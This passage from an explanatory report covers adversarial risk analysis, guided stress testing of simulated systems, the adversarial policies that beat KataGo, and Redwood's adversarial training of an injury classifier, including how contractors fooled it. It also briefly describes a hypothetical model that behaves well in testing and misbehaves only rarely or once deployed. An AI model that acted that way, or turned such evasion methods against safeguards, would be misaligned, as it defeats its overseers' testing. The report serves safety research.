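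If the defender puts about 6.7 units at X and 3.3 at Y, the damage is 66.7 at either site, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. This raises the average damage from storms by 1.7 units but lowers the damage from an attack by 13.3. Splitting the budget in proportion to potential damage results in damage of 72.2 at X and 62.2 at Y, which is worse than equal damage at both sites, against storms as well as attackers.

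A later paper, *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems*, applies the same idea to layers of protection, such as those around a school. A defender facing an attacker divides the money so that all layers are equally attractive to attack.

A defence spread in this way can still protect some things more than others. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), a mathematical model of attacks on language models, finds diminishing returns to the defence budget. When protection against one attack gives only limited protection against others, it recommends concentrating on high-risk groups of attacks and on safeguards that work against many attacks. Golany and colleagues' defender also spends unevenly, because levelling the damage takes more money at some sites than at others.

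A defender often does not know whether an attacker is strategic. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, calculated the consequences of guessing wrong, using estimated losses for 47 US urban areas and a budget of $675 million. Their strategic attacker sees the defences and picks the target with the largest expected loss, while their non-strategic attacker chooses targets with fixed probabilities. Assuming a strategic attacker worked at least as well as assuming a non-strategic one unless the probability of a non-strategic attacker exceeded a threshold. That threshold was at least 73% in the main examples, fell as low as 58% with other budgets, and could fall below 50% in extreme cases.

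This result supports planning for strategic attackers, but only in places where attacks are likely. Shan and Zhuang held the overall probability of an attack fixed and left out deterrence, so a defender cannot use their model to estimate how likely an attack is.

### The case for probabilistic risk assessment

Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and colleagues (2010), who had defended the method in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. Ezell and colleagues considered expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They wrote that all probabilities, whether for attacks or natural hazards, depend on what the person estimating them knows. Ezell and Collins later replied that intelligence analysts do take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that Brown and Cox had not shown that their methods would scale beyond toy examples.

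Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take into account knowledge that only the attacker has. They added that a toy example is enough to disprove a general claim.

Ezell had also pointed to a US military project for forecasting political crises, which aimed at 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation that found naive models could come close to that target by relying largely on each country's recent past. A model that used only the past would miss every new outbreak of conflict, and those were the cases people wanted to predict. Its high average accuracy would hide these misses, much as a low failure probability can hide a failure regime.

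The figure of 576,000 lives is an ordinary expected value, which a defender can calculate with a decision tree that includes the attacker's research. Brown and Cox agree that analysts can build such models. Their example therefore counts against assigning the attacker a fixed probability, not against using probabilities at all. But a decision tree only helps if the defender knows roughly what the attacker can find out, which may be unknown for a new kind of AI system.

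Ezell and colleagues are also right that a government has to compare risks somehow, since it cannot prepare for everything. Even with robust optimisation, somebody has to judge which worst cases are plausible to justify spending money on one rather than another.

### Budgets, deterrence and other targets

A worst-case calculation can make an attacker seem unlimited, but attackers have budgets and other things to do. In Bier's model, an attack on a target is worthwhile only if

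a × p > K

where a is the value of success to the attacker, p is the chance of success, and K is the opportunity cost. K covers the money and effort the attack takes and can include the expected cost of retaliation. A defender can deter an attack by lowering p or raising K. When there are too many targets to protect individually, Bier argues, raising K may work better, for instance through intelligence work that makes plots easier to stop.

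The attacker may instead move to another target. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only owners of buildings with more than 100 storeys install it. If attackers choose buildings of 99 storeys instead, the owners of the tallest buildings are safer but society gains very little. An AI company that strengthens its safeguards may likewise send attackers to a competitor with weaker ones.

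Attackers can also respond to a better defence by trying harder. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) modelled a defender who protects against both and an attacker who chooses how much effort to make. In one of their examples, the chance of damage is a/(10(a + d + c)), where a now stands for the attacker's effort, d is spending on defence and c is the target's built-in security.

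If c is 1 and the attacker values success at 1,000 units of effort, the attacker puts 9 units into attacking an undefended target and has a 9% chance of causing damage. If the defender spends 24, the attacker's effort rises to 25 and the chance falls to 5%. Had the attacker's effort stayed at 9, the chance would have fallen to 2.6%. If the defender spends 99, the attacker gives up.

The same model supports the view that defense against adversaries should not dominate planners' budgets. As the number of targets grows, protecting them individually from attack becomes less cost-effective, because the attacker can move to a weaker one. Protection against natural disasters and protection that works whatever the cause then become relatively more valuable. For an AI system, the latter might be a limit on how much damage the system can do before a person intervenes, which helps whether the failure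 comes from bad luck or malice. Zhuang and Bier wrote that the model was meant for qualitative insight, not specific decisions, because its inputs are hard to estimate.

### Disruption instead of profit

Bier's inequality also shows why the attacker's goal matters. Suppose an attack costs $100,000. A fraudster who would make $1 million from a success gives up once the chance of success falls below 10%. A hostile state that would pay $100 million to disrupt the same system gives up only when the chance falls below 0.1%. A defence that cuts the chance to 5% would therefore deter the fraudster but not the state.

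A fraudster usually needs the system to keep running so that they can use the flaw many times unnoticed. An attacker who wants disruption may be satisfied with one spectacular success, and so has less reason to save the flaw for later or hide its use. This makes the 100,000 copies a more tempting target. Disrupting one delivery robot achieves very little, but stopping every delivery robot in a country might be worth years of preparation. Zhuang and Bier showed that an attacker who is risk-seeking about damage may strike two targets together even if neither would be worth attacking alone. They suggest this may help explain why the September 11, 2001 terrorists chose four targets.

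Deflection works poorly against a dedicated adversary, who gains little from success against another system. Such an adversary can also keep trying. If each campaign has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 64%, provided that the defender neither catches the attacker nor learns from the failures. Stronger defences could also make an attack more attractive. Bier notes that some hackers take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, and that terrorists may get more publicity from hitting such targets.

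An attacker who wants to paralyse a city's transport could look for a rare flaw in its self-driving cars, but could also cut the power supply. The flaw matters only if exploiting it takes fewer resources, carries less risk or does more damage than the other options. A motive for disruption therefore does not by itself show that anyone will search an AI system for its failure regimes.

### When a plan must assume a dedicated adversary

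Nobody can derive the need to plan for a dedicated adversary from the difference between an average and a maximum alone. The argument also needs these premises:

1. After testing, the system still has a failure regime that would be catastrophic.
2. A capable party wants that catastrophe, or wants something that would cause it.
3. That party can find the failure regime at a cost it can bear, before the developers find and fix it.
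4. It can bring about the triggering situation in the real system, and in many copies if the harm depends on simultaneous failure.
5. It prefers this attack to its alternatives, and the threat of punishment does not deter it.
6. Planning for the attack costs less than the harm the plan would prevent.

The first five premises are empirical, and the sixth combines empirical estimates with a judgement about how bad the harm would be. If the first five hold, a low failure probability in ordinary use is no longer reassuring. If the adversary has no access to the system or has an easier way to cause the same harm, the flaw may stay harmless until ordinary use happens to trigger it. Attackers ignore most known software flaws, so the existence of a flaw is weak evidence that someone will use it.

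Some evidence suggests that violent attackers choose their targets strategically. *How Does Terrorism Risk Vary Across Space And Time?*, a study of terrorist attacks in Israel from 1949 to 2004, found that attackers favoured places that were easier to reach from their bases and closer to centres of government. A long period without an attack was a sign of lower risk for most places, but of higher risk for important ones, such as national or regional capitals. If the same is true of AI systems, a long period without an attack is least reassuring for the systems that adversaries most want to disrupt. But findings about terrorists in one country may not apply well to people who attack software, who can work from anywhere and face less physical danger.

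Much less is known about attackers' abilities. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attacker who studies the defences of a financial system run by AI agents. In the model, only sufficiently attractive targets draw attacks, and defences can deter attackers or deflect them to other targets. The paper acknowledges that the attacker's aims, costs and, above all, the offensive power that AI provides are unknown. AI that makes searching easier could let many people find a failure regime that no one previously had the resources to look for.

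Planners can sometimes decide without a precise probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a $50 million defence would halve an adversary's chance of causing it. If an undefended system would certainly fail under attack, the defence is worth its price when the chance of a serious attempt is above 1 in 1,000. If an attempt would succeed only one time in ten, the threshold rises to 1 in 100. Official plans already list some of the potential adversaries, and for each one planners need to judge only whether the chance of an attempt exceeds the threshold.

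## Simulation and game experiments: aircraft, cars, robots and Go

In an experiment with a simulated robot that occasionally fell over, a guided search was 3,000 times more efficient than random testing at finding failures. Simulation suits research on rare failures because crashes do no damage and the program can record each one without relying on a fallible judge. If the simulator is fast enough, researchers can also run millions of random tests to measure the true failure rate, then check how much sooner a guided search finds a failure.

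### Learning from weaker versions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested two kinds of agent, which are programs that learn to act by trial and error. One kept a simulated humanoid standing, and any fall counted as a catastrophic failure. The other drove a simulated car, and any collision with a wall counted as one. For each run, or episode, the simulator randomly chose a starting condition, either the humanoid's posture or the shape of the car's track.

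After training for 300,000 episodes, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it on another 300,000 random episodes would still have had about a 7% chance of finding no falls. The researchers wanted to train a program to predict which postures were dangerous, but an agent this reliable produced very few falls for the program to learn from.

They solved this by using the failures of earlier versions of the same agent. The humanoid fell often early in training, and the training records contained each starting posture, the stage of training and whether the agent fell. A neural network, the failure predictor, learned from these records to estimate f(x, θ), the probability that version θ of the agent fails from starting condition x.

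The predictor can be useful even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose the true failure probability is g(x) × h(θ), where g measures how awkward the starting posture x is and h measures how failure-prone the version θ is. The predictor can learn g from weak versions, which fall often, and g is enough to rank starting postures for the strong version. If its estimate of h is ten times too high, the ranking stays the same.

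To look for a failure, the tester draws a batch of starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, runs the predictor on all of them, and simulates only the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent does not fail, the tester draws a new batch. This saves time because the predictor runs much faster than the simulator. The results below are medians for five separately trained agents of each kind.

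| | Humanoid | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Average random episodes until a failure | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Average guided episodes until a failure | 33 | 5 |
| Reduction in episodes | 3,100-fold | 198-fold |
| Time until a failure, random search | 77 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Time until a failure, guided search | 6 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 70 minutes | 5 minutes |

If we include the time to train the predictor, the first failure is found 61 times sooner for the humanoid and 27 times sooner for the car. Later failures need no further training, so their speedup is closer to the larger figures, which exclude training time.

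Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of replaying every starting condition that had caused a failure during training. For the humanoid, this usually took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, still far fewer than random testing. But it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, although that agent could still fall. The agent had learned to handle the specific postures that had made it fall in training, but it still had the underlying weakness.

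### How importance sampling corrects the estimate

A guided search finds failures far more often than they occur in use. One fall in 33 guided episodes suggests a failure rate of 3%, when the true rate is about 1 in 110,000. Importance sampling removes this distortion by giving each test a weight. Let u(x) be how often starting condition x occurs in ordinary use and q(x) how often it occurs in the test. After n tests, the estimated failure probability is

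P̂ = (1/n) × Σ [u(xₜ) / q(xₜ)] × cₜ

where xₜ is the starting condition in test t, and cₜ is 1 if that test ends in failure and 0 if it does not.

Suppose one posture in 1,000 is awkward, the humanoid falls from awkward postures 1% of the time, and it never falls otherwise. The true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 random tests would probably find no falls. If the tester uses awkward postures in half the tests, they appear 500 times as often as in ordinary use, and about 50 of the 10,000 tests end in a fall. To correct for this, the tester counts each fall as 1/500 of a fall. The estimated failure probability is 50 × (1/500) ÷ 10,000, which is 1 in 100,000.

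The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true failure probability. The test draws starting condition x with probability q(x), and multiplying by the weight u(x)/q(x) gives u(x). This works for any q that is nonzero wherever a failure could occur, so a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift its average.

Noise is lowest when q is proportional to u(x) × √f(x). To sample from this q, the tester draws a starting condition from ordinary use, keeps it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draws again. The square root appears because the same start may end in a fall on one run and not on the next, so running some tests from less risky starts reduces the noise.

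Measuring the failure rate took many more tests than finding one failure. To have a 95% chance of getting within a factor of three of the true rate, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 guided episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 random ones, and 750 for the car, compared with 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because the estimate has to account for every important kind of failure, not just the easiest one to find.

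They also tried to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tester could only choose among those 36 at random. Guided testing quickly exposed the weak versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable as the random tester's choice.

### When strong and weak versions fail differently

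The method assumes that strong and weak versions fail in related ways. Suppose instead that the humanoid in the worked example also falls every time from one posture in 10,000, which the predictor rates as ordinary because earlier versions handled it well. The true failure probability is now eleven times as high. The guided test uses ordinary-looking postures half as often as random testing does, so 10,000 guided tests miss the new problem 61% of the time, compared with 37% for 10,000 random tests. Most testers using the guided test would therefore report a figure eleven times too low. The estimate is still unbiased, because the tests that do find the problem push it well above the true value.

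Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided tests side by side, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Their failure predictor for the humanoid also assigned higher risks to postures unlike any in its training data. These precautions help little if the failure is too rare for random testing to find and the situation resembles the training data.

The assumption held well for the two simulated agents but may be less safe for language models, which can acquire new abilities as they improve. For instance, a model that cannot tell a test from real use cannot behave well only in tests, so the record of its failures would include no examples of that problem.

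Where the assumption does hold, developers have an advantage over outside attackers because they have the training records and earlier versions, which most attackers lack.

### Likely paths to a mid-air collision

The DeepMind search varied only how each episode began. In many real systems, a failure develops through a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Adaptive stress testing searches these sequences by training a second program to control the environment step by step, much as Christiano's adversary B does.

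*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The researchers searched its prototypes for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

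A simulated pilot can always cause a collision by swerving into the other aircraft at the last moment, but such an example teaches the designers very little. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most likely path to a failure, and built this aim into the search program's rewards:

- At each step, the program chooses a disturbance x, such as a pilot's turn, in the current state s, and receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of how probable that disturbance is.
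- If the encounter ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d is how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.
- If the encounter ends in a failure, it receives a fixed reward R, which is large enough to make any failure better than a near miss.

The logarithm makes the program prefer likely paths, because adding the logarithms of the probabilities along a path gives the logarithm of their product, which is the probability of the whole path. A path with a 1-in-10 event followed by a 1-in-100 event has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A path with two 1-in-20 events has a probability of 1 in 400, so it earns more. The penalty −d guides the search before it has found any failure, because it shows which attempts came close. The DeepMind predictor, by contrast, learned only from whether each episode ended in a fall.

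The search program can work without access to the system's internals. The ACAS X prototype came as compiled software with a hidden memory, so the researchers let the program choose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Reusing a sequence of seeds reproduces the same encounter exactly, so the program can return to a promising moment and try a different continuation, and engineers can replay any failure it finds.

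The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. The encounters began with aircraft on courses likely to bring them together, and the search program then steered the simulations toward collisions, so these percentages are not estimates of risk. In 75 million simulated encounters without this steering, a later ACAS X prototype had a 0.036% probability of a near collision, compared with 0.044% for TCAS.

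Several near collisions resulted from bad timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to react to a first instruction, and the aircraft sometimes crossed in altitude during that delay, so the one told to climb started from below the other. In other cases, a pilot manoeuvred hard against the instruction before obeying it. The researchers considered this very rare in practice, and the system handled most such cases.

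The most useful result came from the encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave them all the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. Under the model, this path had a probability density nearly six billion times that of another failure, in which one aircraft was caught between two others. The developers already knew about the coordination problem and were working on it. Its rediscovery served as an unplanned version of Kaur's positive control by showing that the search could find a known flaw.

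Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search program for making one fail while the other succeeded. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. A developer could use the same method to look for new weaknesses in an update, even if the update is safer on average.

### A commercial truck

For years, researchers demonstrated these methods mostly on simple academic driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The trucking company Torc Robotics employs three of the authors and helped fund the study. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway while errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. A standard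 academic driving model crashed in 40% of random runs. The commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs, but by the rule of three, its crash rate under those conditions could still be as high as 0.15%.

The researchers then used two guided methods, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. The diffusion method trains a generative model to produce patterns of sensor error, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the model on those. After 1,000 training runs for each method, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and the diffusion method in about 3%.

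The diffusion method may be more useful than adaptive stress testing, despite its lower success rate. Adaptive stress testing showed mode collapse, meaning that it kept finding variations on the same failure, and it relied on much less likely errors. The diffusion method found a more varied set of collisions, and the errors behind them were about as likely as those in ordinary random runs. It cost about 52 cents of cloud computing per collision. Of its nine collisions, four were physically unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and five were failures of the planner.

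A count of failures can mislead if many of them belong to one failure regime. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 test scenarios of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive. Warner and colleagues dealt with repetition by grouping similar patterns of sensor error and reconstructing a typical pattern for each group. These typical patterns caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried, so an engineer could study a few of them instead of hundreds of crashes.

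Subset simulation, a related technique that companies already use, divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If each of six steps has a 1-in-10 chance of following from the one before, the failure has a probability of one in a million, yet each step is common enough to measure. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they used similar methods but struggled when many features of a scenario could vary. Uesato and colleagues considered subset simulation unsuitable for their humanoid because it requires a score for how close each run came to failure, and they recorded only whether the agent fell.

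### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The searches for aircraft and truck failures penalised unlikely events, but researchers who attacked the Go program KataGo had no reason to penalise unlikely moves, because a player may make any legal move.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and became the strongest publicly available Go program. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and each position it examines counts as a visit. With as few as 64 visits per move, it plays better than any human.

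In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They assumed that the attacker could run a copy of KataGo on any position but could not read its network's weights, and that KataGo did not change during the attack. The adversary learned from its own moves in games against this copy. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It lost almost every game at first, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

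The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

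They repeated the attack against the patched program, and a new adversary found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually remained more than 99% confident of winning until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. This cyclic attack, which took about 14% of KataGo's training compute, won:

- all of 1,000 games against KataGo without search
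- 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move
- 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware

The adversary was a terrible Go player because it had learned to make one opponent blunder and very little else. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to the game records in *Human games*.

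A person could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that in another series, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

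Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to novices. People who adapted the strategy by hand did much better against several programs.

Go enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in that time. A likely reason is that large rings rarely arise in normal games. For the same reason, few appeared in the games KataGo played against itself, so it had little opportunity to learn to handle them.

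The experiment also provides some evidence against the assumption behind DeepMind's failure predictor. The finished cyclic attack worked well against a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack that worked on that much earlier version did not transfer well to the two later ones. A weak version's failures may therefore be a good guide to a strong version's only when the two are fairly close in ability.

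### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the new version of KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested an extended version of this defence, made by KataGo's developers, and two other defences. In one, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which is good at recognising local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can more easily relate distant parts of the board. New adversaries beat all three defences. The 27% in the table comes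 from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | Attack trained afterwards | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
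| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic attack, continued from the ninth round's adversary line | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Cyclic attack by an adversary from outside the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same outside adversary after more training | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. A person who understands the original attack can easily defend against these variations, but the networks apparently learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general idea. Similarly, DeepMind's humanoid learned to handle the postures in its training records but could still fall from others.

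The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the outside adversary did well against a defender with 512 visits but won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, where the original attack had won 97% against the undefended program. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take too much computing to be practical. The obstacle is the computing needed to find attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Finding varied attacks with less computing would therefore help the defence.

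Even so, an outside attacker needed far less compute than the defended program had used in total. The adversary that won 81% of its games trained with less than 5% of that compute, and the gift attack took 6%. An attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has not removed.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later defence that combines KataGo's usual type of network with transformer layers. In tests on positions from 24 of the original adversary's games, the defence reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. These tests measured resistance to an attack that already existed, and KataGo's own defence had passed that kind of test before new adversaries beat it.

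The KataGo project has since released a transformer-based network, which AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, describes as significantly stronger in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Its greater strength is only weak evidence that the cyclic weakness has gone, because Tseng and colleagues beat their own transformer with a cyclic attack.

It is hard to know how far these results apply outside Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that they should be easy to defend, since they are far better than humans, the attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and every game is already a contest against an opponent. But the attacker could play against a frozen copy of the program as often as it liked, with no risk of detection. A company that monitors its users and updates its system during an attack would be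 a harder target.

### Ordinary situations and created ones

The experiments gave their searchers different kinds of freedom:

| Experiment | What the searcher controls | Preference for likely situations |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues: humanoid and car | Starting conditions | Draws them only from the ordinary distribution |
| Lee and colleagues: aircraft | Pilots' manoeuvres at each step | Earns more for likely manoeuvres |
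| Warner and colleagues: truck | Errors in the other vehicle's perceived position | Favours likely errors |
| Wang and colleagues: KataGo | All of one player's moves | None |

Random testing would eventually have found the humanoid's dangerous postures, and the near mid-air collisions could in principle happen without anyone intending them. The search found these failures sooner. KataGo's opponent instead steered each game towards positions that normal players almost never reach.

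Importance sampling would not have revealed this weakness to KataGo's developers. Even if a tester had found the ring positions, their weight u(x)/q(x) would have been close to zero, because u(x) is their frequency in normal games. The final estimate would have correctly shown that KataGo almost never loses this way in ordinary play. Yet the same program lost 97% of its games to an opponent that most amateurs could beat, so the maximum of f was far above its average in a working system.

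A developer who worries about attackers can still use a guided search, but should leave out the weights and should not penalise a situation for being unlikely if an attacker could easily bring it about. The developer then has to decide what an attacker could control. In Go, the rules determine this. It is harder to decide for cars, since an attacker might control one car or a road sign but not the weather or the other traffic. A search that allows only natural sensor noise will miss some disasters that an attacker could easily cause.

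### What a simulator leaves out

A simulated game of Go is the same as a real one, so a weakness found in training is also a weakness in actual play. A weakness found in a simulated aircraft, truck or robot may not exist in the real one. Similarly, an importance-sampling estimate may be unbiased for the simulator and still be wrong about the world, because the simulator contains only what its programmers put into it.

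Lee and colleagues gave their simulated aircraft perfect sensors and simulated pilots who obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay. They also left out the early warnings that make real pilots aware of nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres in their results are even rarer than the model predicts. In Warner and colleagues' simulation, the truck misjudged the position of the nearest vehicle but never lost sight of it. They took the size of the errors from a safety requirement, not from measurements of a real sensor. They reasoned that a sensor that meets the requirement should make no larger errors, so the real truck should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This reasoning covers only the kind of error they modelled, and not failures that begin in other ways, such as when protesters disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

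A simulation may therefore produce failures that could not happen in reality and miss others that could. Engineers can check for the first problem by reconstructing a simulated failure on a test track, but they have no equivalent check for events that nobody thought to simulate. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their collisions would occur on a real road. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* found that some other studies report failure rates without any evidence that these reflect real-world outcomes.

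Simulation might at least reduce the amount of physical testing. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles assumes ordinary driving, and a test fleet could drive mainly on difficult routes. However, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) found no study that calculated how many ordinary miles a difficult mile could replace. Importance sampling could in principle provide this number, but the weights depend on how often each difficult situation occurs on real roads. If developers think a dangerous situation is ten times rarer than it is, they will underestimate the risk from it by a factor of ten, however many tests they run.

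## Language model experiments: finding and measuring rare outputs

DeepMind's simulated humanoid could start twice from the same posture and fall only once, so its failures depended partly on the posture and partly on chance. A language model's failures likewise depend on both the request and chance. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally picks the next one at random according to those probabilities. Two people who type the same request can therefore get different results, such as a refusal and a harmful answer.

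### Unusual inputs and unlucky draws

A harmful output may be rare because hardly anyone types the input that leads to it, or because it is an unlikely answer to a common input. Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any prompt. Both fail on a random prompt with the same probability, so a test that samples one answer to each random prompt cannot distinguish them.

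An attacker who finds A's bad prompt can make A fail every time. B has no such prompt, so an attacker needs a million attempts on average for each failure. Once A's developers know the bad prompt, they can train the model on it. B's developers can instead limit how often anyone repeats a request.

The distinction also matters for a model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Ziegler considered this case in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 podcast interview. Such a model could wait to misbehave until an input makes clear that it is in real use. If it cannot tell training from use, it could misbehave at random, rarely enough that testing would probably miss it but often enough to happen over years of heavy use. At the time, Ziegler led a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had just tried to measure both kinds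 of failure in one system.

### Redwood's injury filter

Paul Christiano suggested the Redwood project, and its design follows his 2016 proposal. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. One language model read three sentences of a fan fiction story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, then estimated the probability that a character was injured in the new sentence, and the system discarded the sentence if the estimate was too high. Any injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophic failure.

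The team could set a strict threshold with little loss of quality. It rejected every sentence that the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury, which also removed a quarter of the harmless text. When people compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones 49% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

This baseline classifier was already very reliable on ordinary text before any adversarial training. People found injuries in 2,447 of 100,033 random snippets, and the classifier missed two of these. It let through about 73,000 snippets in total, so roughly 0.003% of those contained an injury. With only two misses, the estimate is imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 10,000.

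Contractors trying to fool the same classifier succeeded every 13 minutes. They used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements to lower it. Redwood estimated that each failure found this way cost about $8. Finding one by labelling random snippets would have cost about $10,000.

Most of this thousandfold time saving came from having people look for failures, not from the tool, since contractors without the tool needed only 20 minutes. The contractors could also write the fourth sentence themselves, including sentences that the story-writing model would almost never have produced.

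Redwood then trained the classifier on three batches of attacks: snippets that contractors wrote by hand, paraphrases of those snippets by the language model GPT-3, and rewrites that contractors made with the tool.

| | Baseline classifier | After all three batches |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to find a failure, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a failure, without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| Injuries missed in the random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

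The training doubled the attackers' work but did not measurably change ordinary reliability. A developer who had looked only at the random test would have concluded that the training did nothing. Encouragingly, attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining weaknesses were old ones the training had missed rather than new ones it had introduced.

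### Redwood's second thoughts

Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing", since the team had hoped for a far more reliable system. A month later, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted under the username dmz, 2022) that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive and that the classifier was not robust against attack. After the paper appeared, a colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier rated it 0.10% likely to contain an injury, which was low enough to pass.

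dmz offered several reasons. The contractors' instructions were to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had been hurt the day before. The training data therefore contained few blatant injuries of the kind that the colleague found. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, which let contractors reuse a trick many times. The classifier may simply have learned to recognise the look of those attacks. If so, part of the doubling in the attackers' time reflects familiarity with one style of attack and would not help against another.

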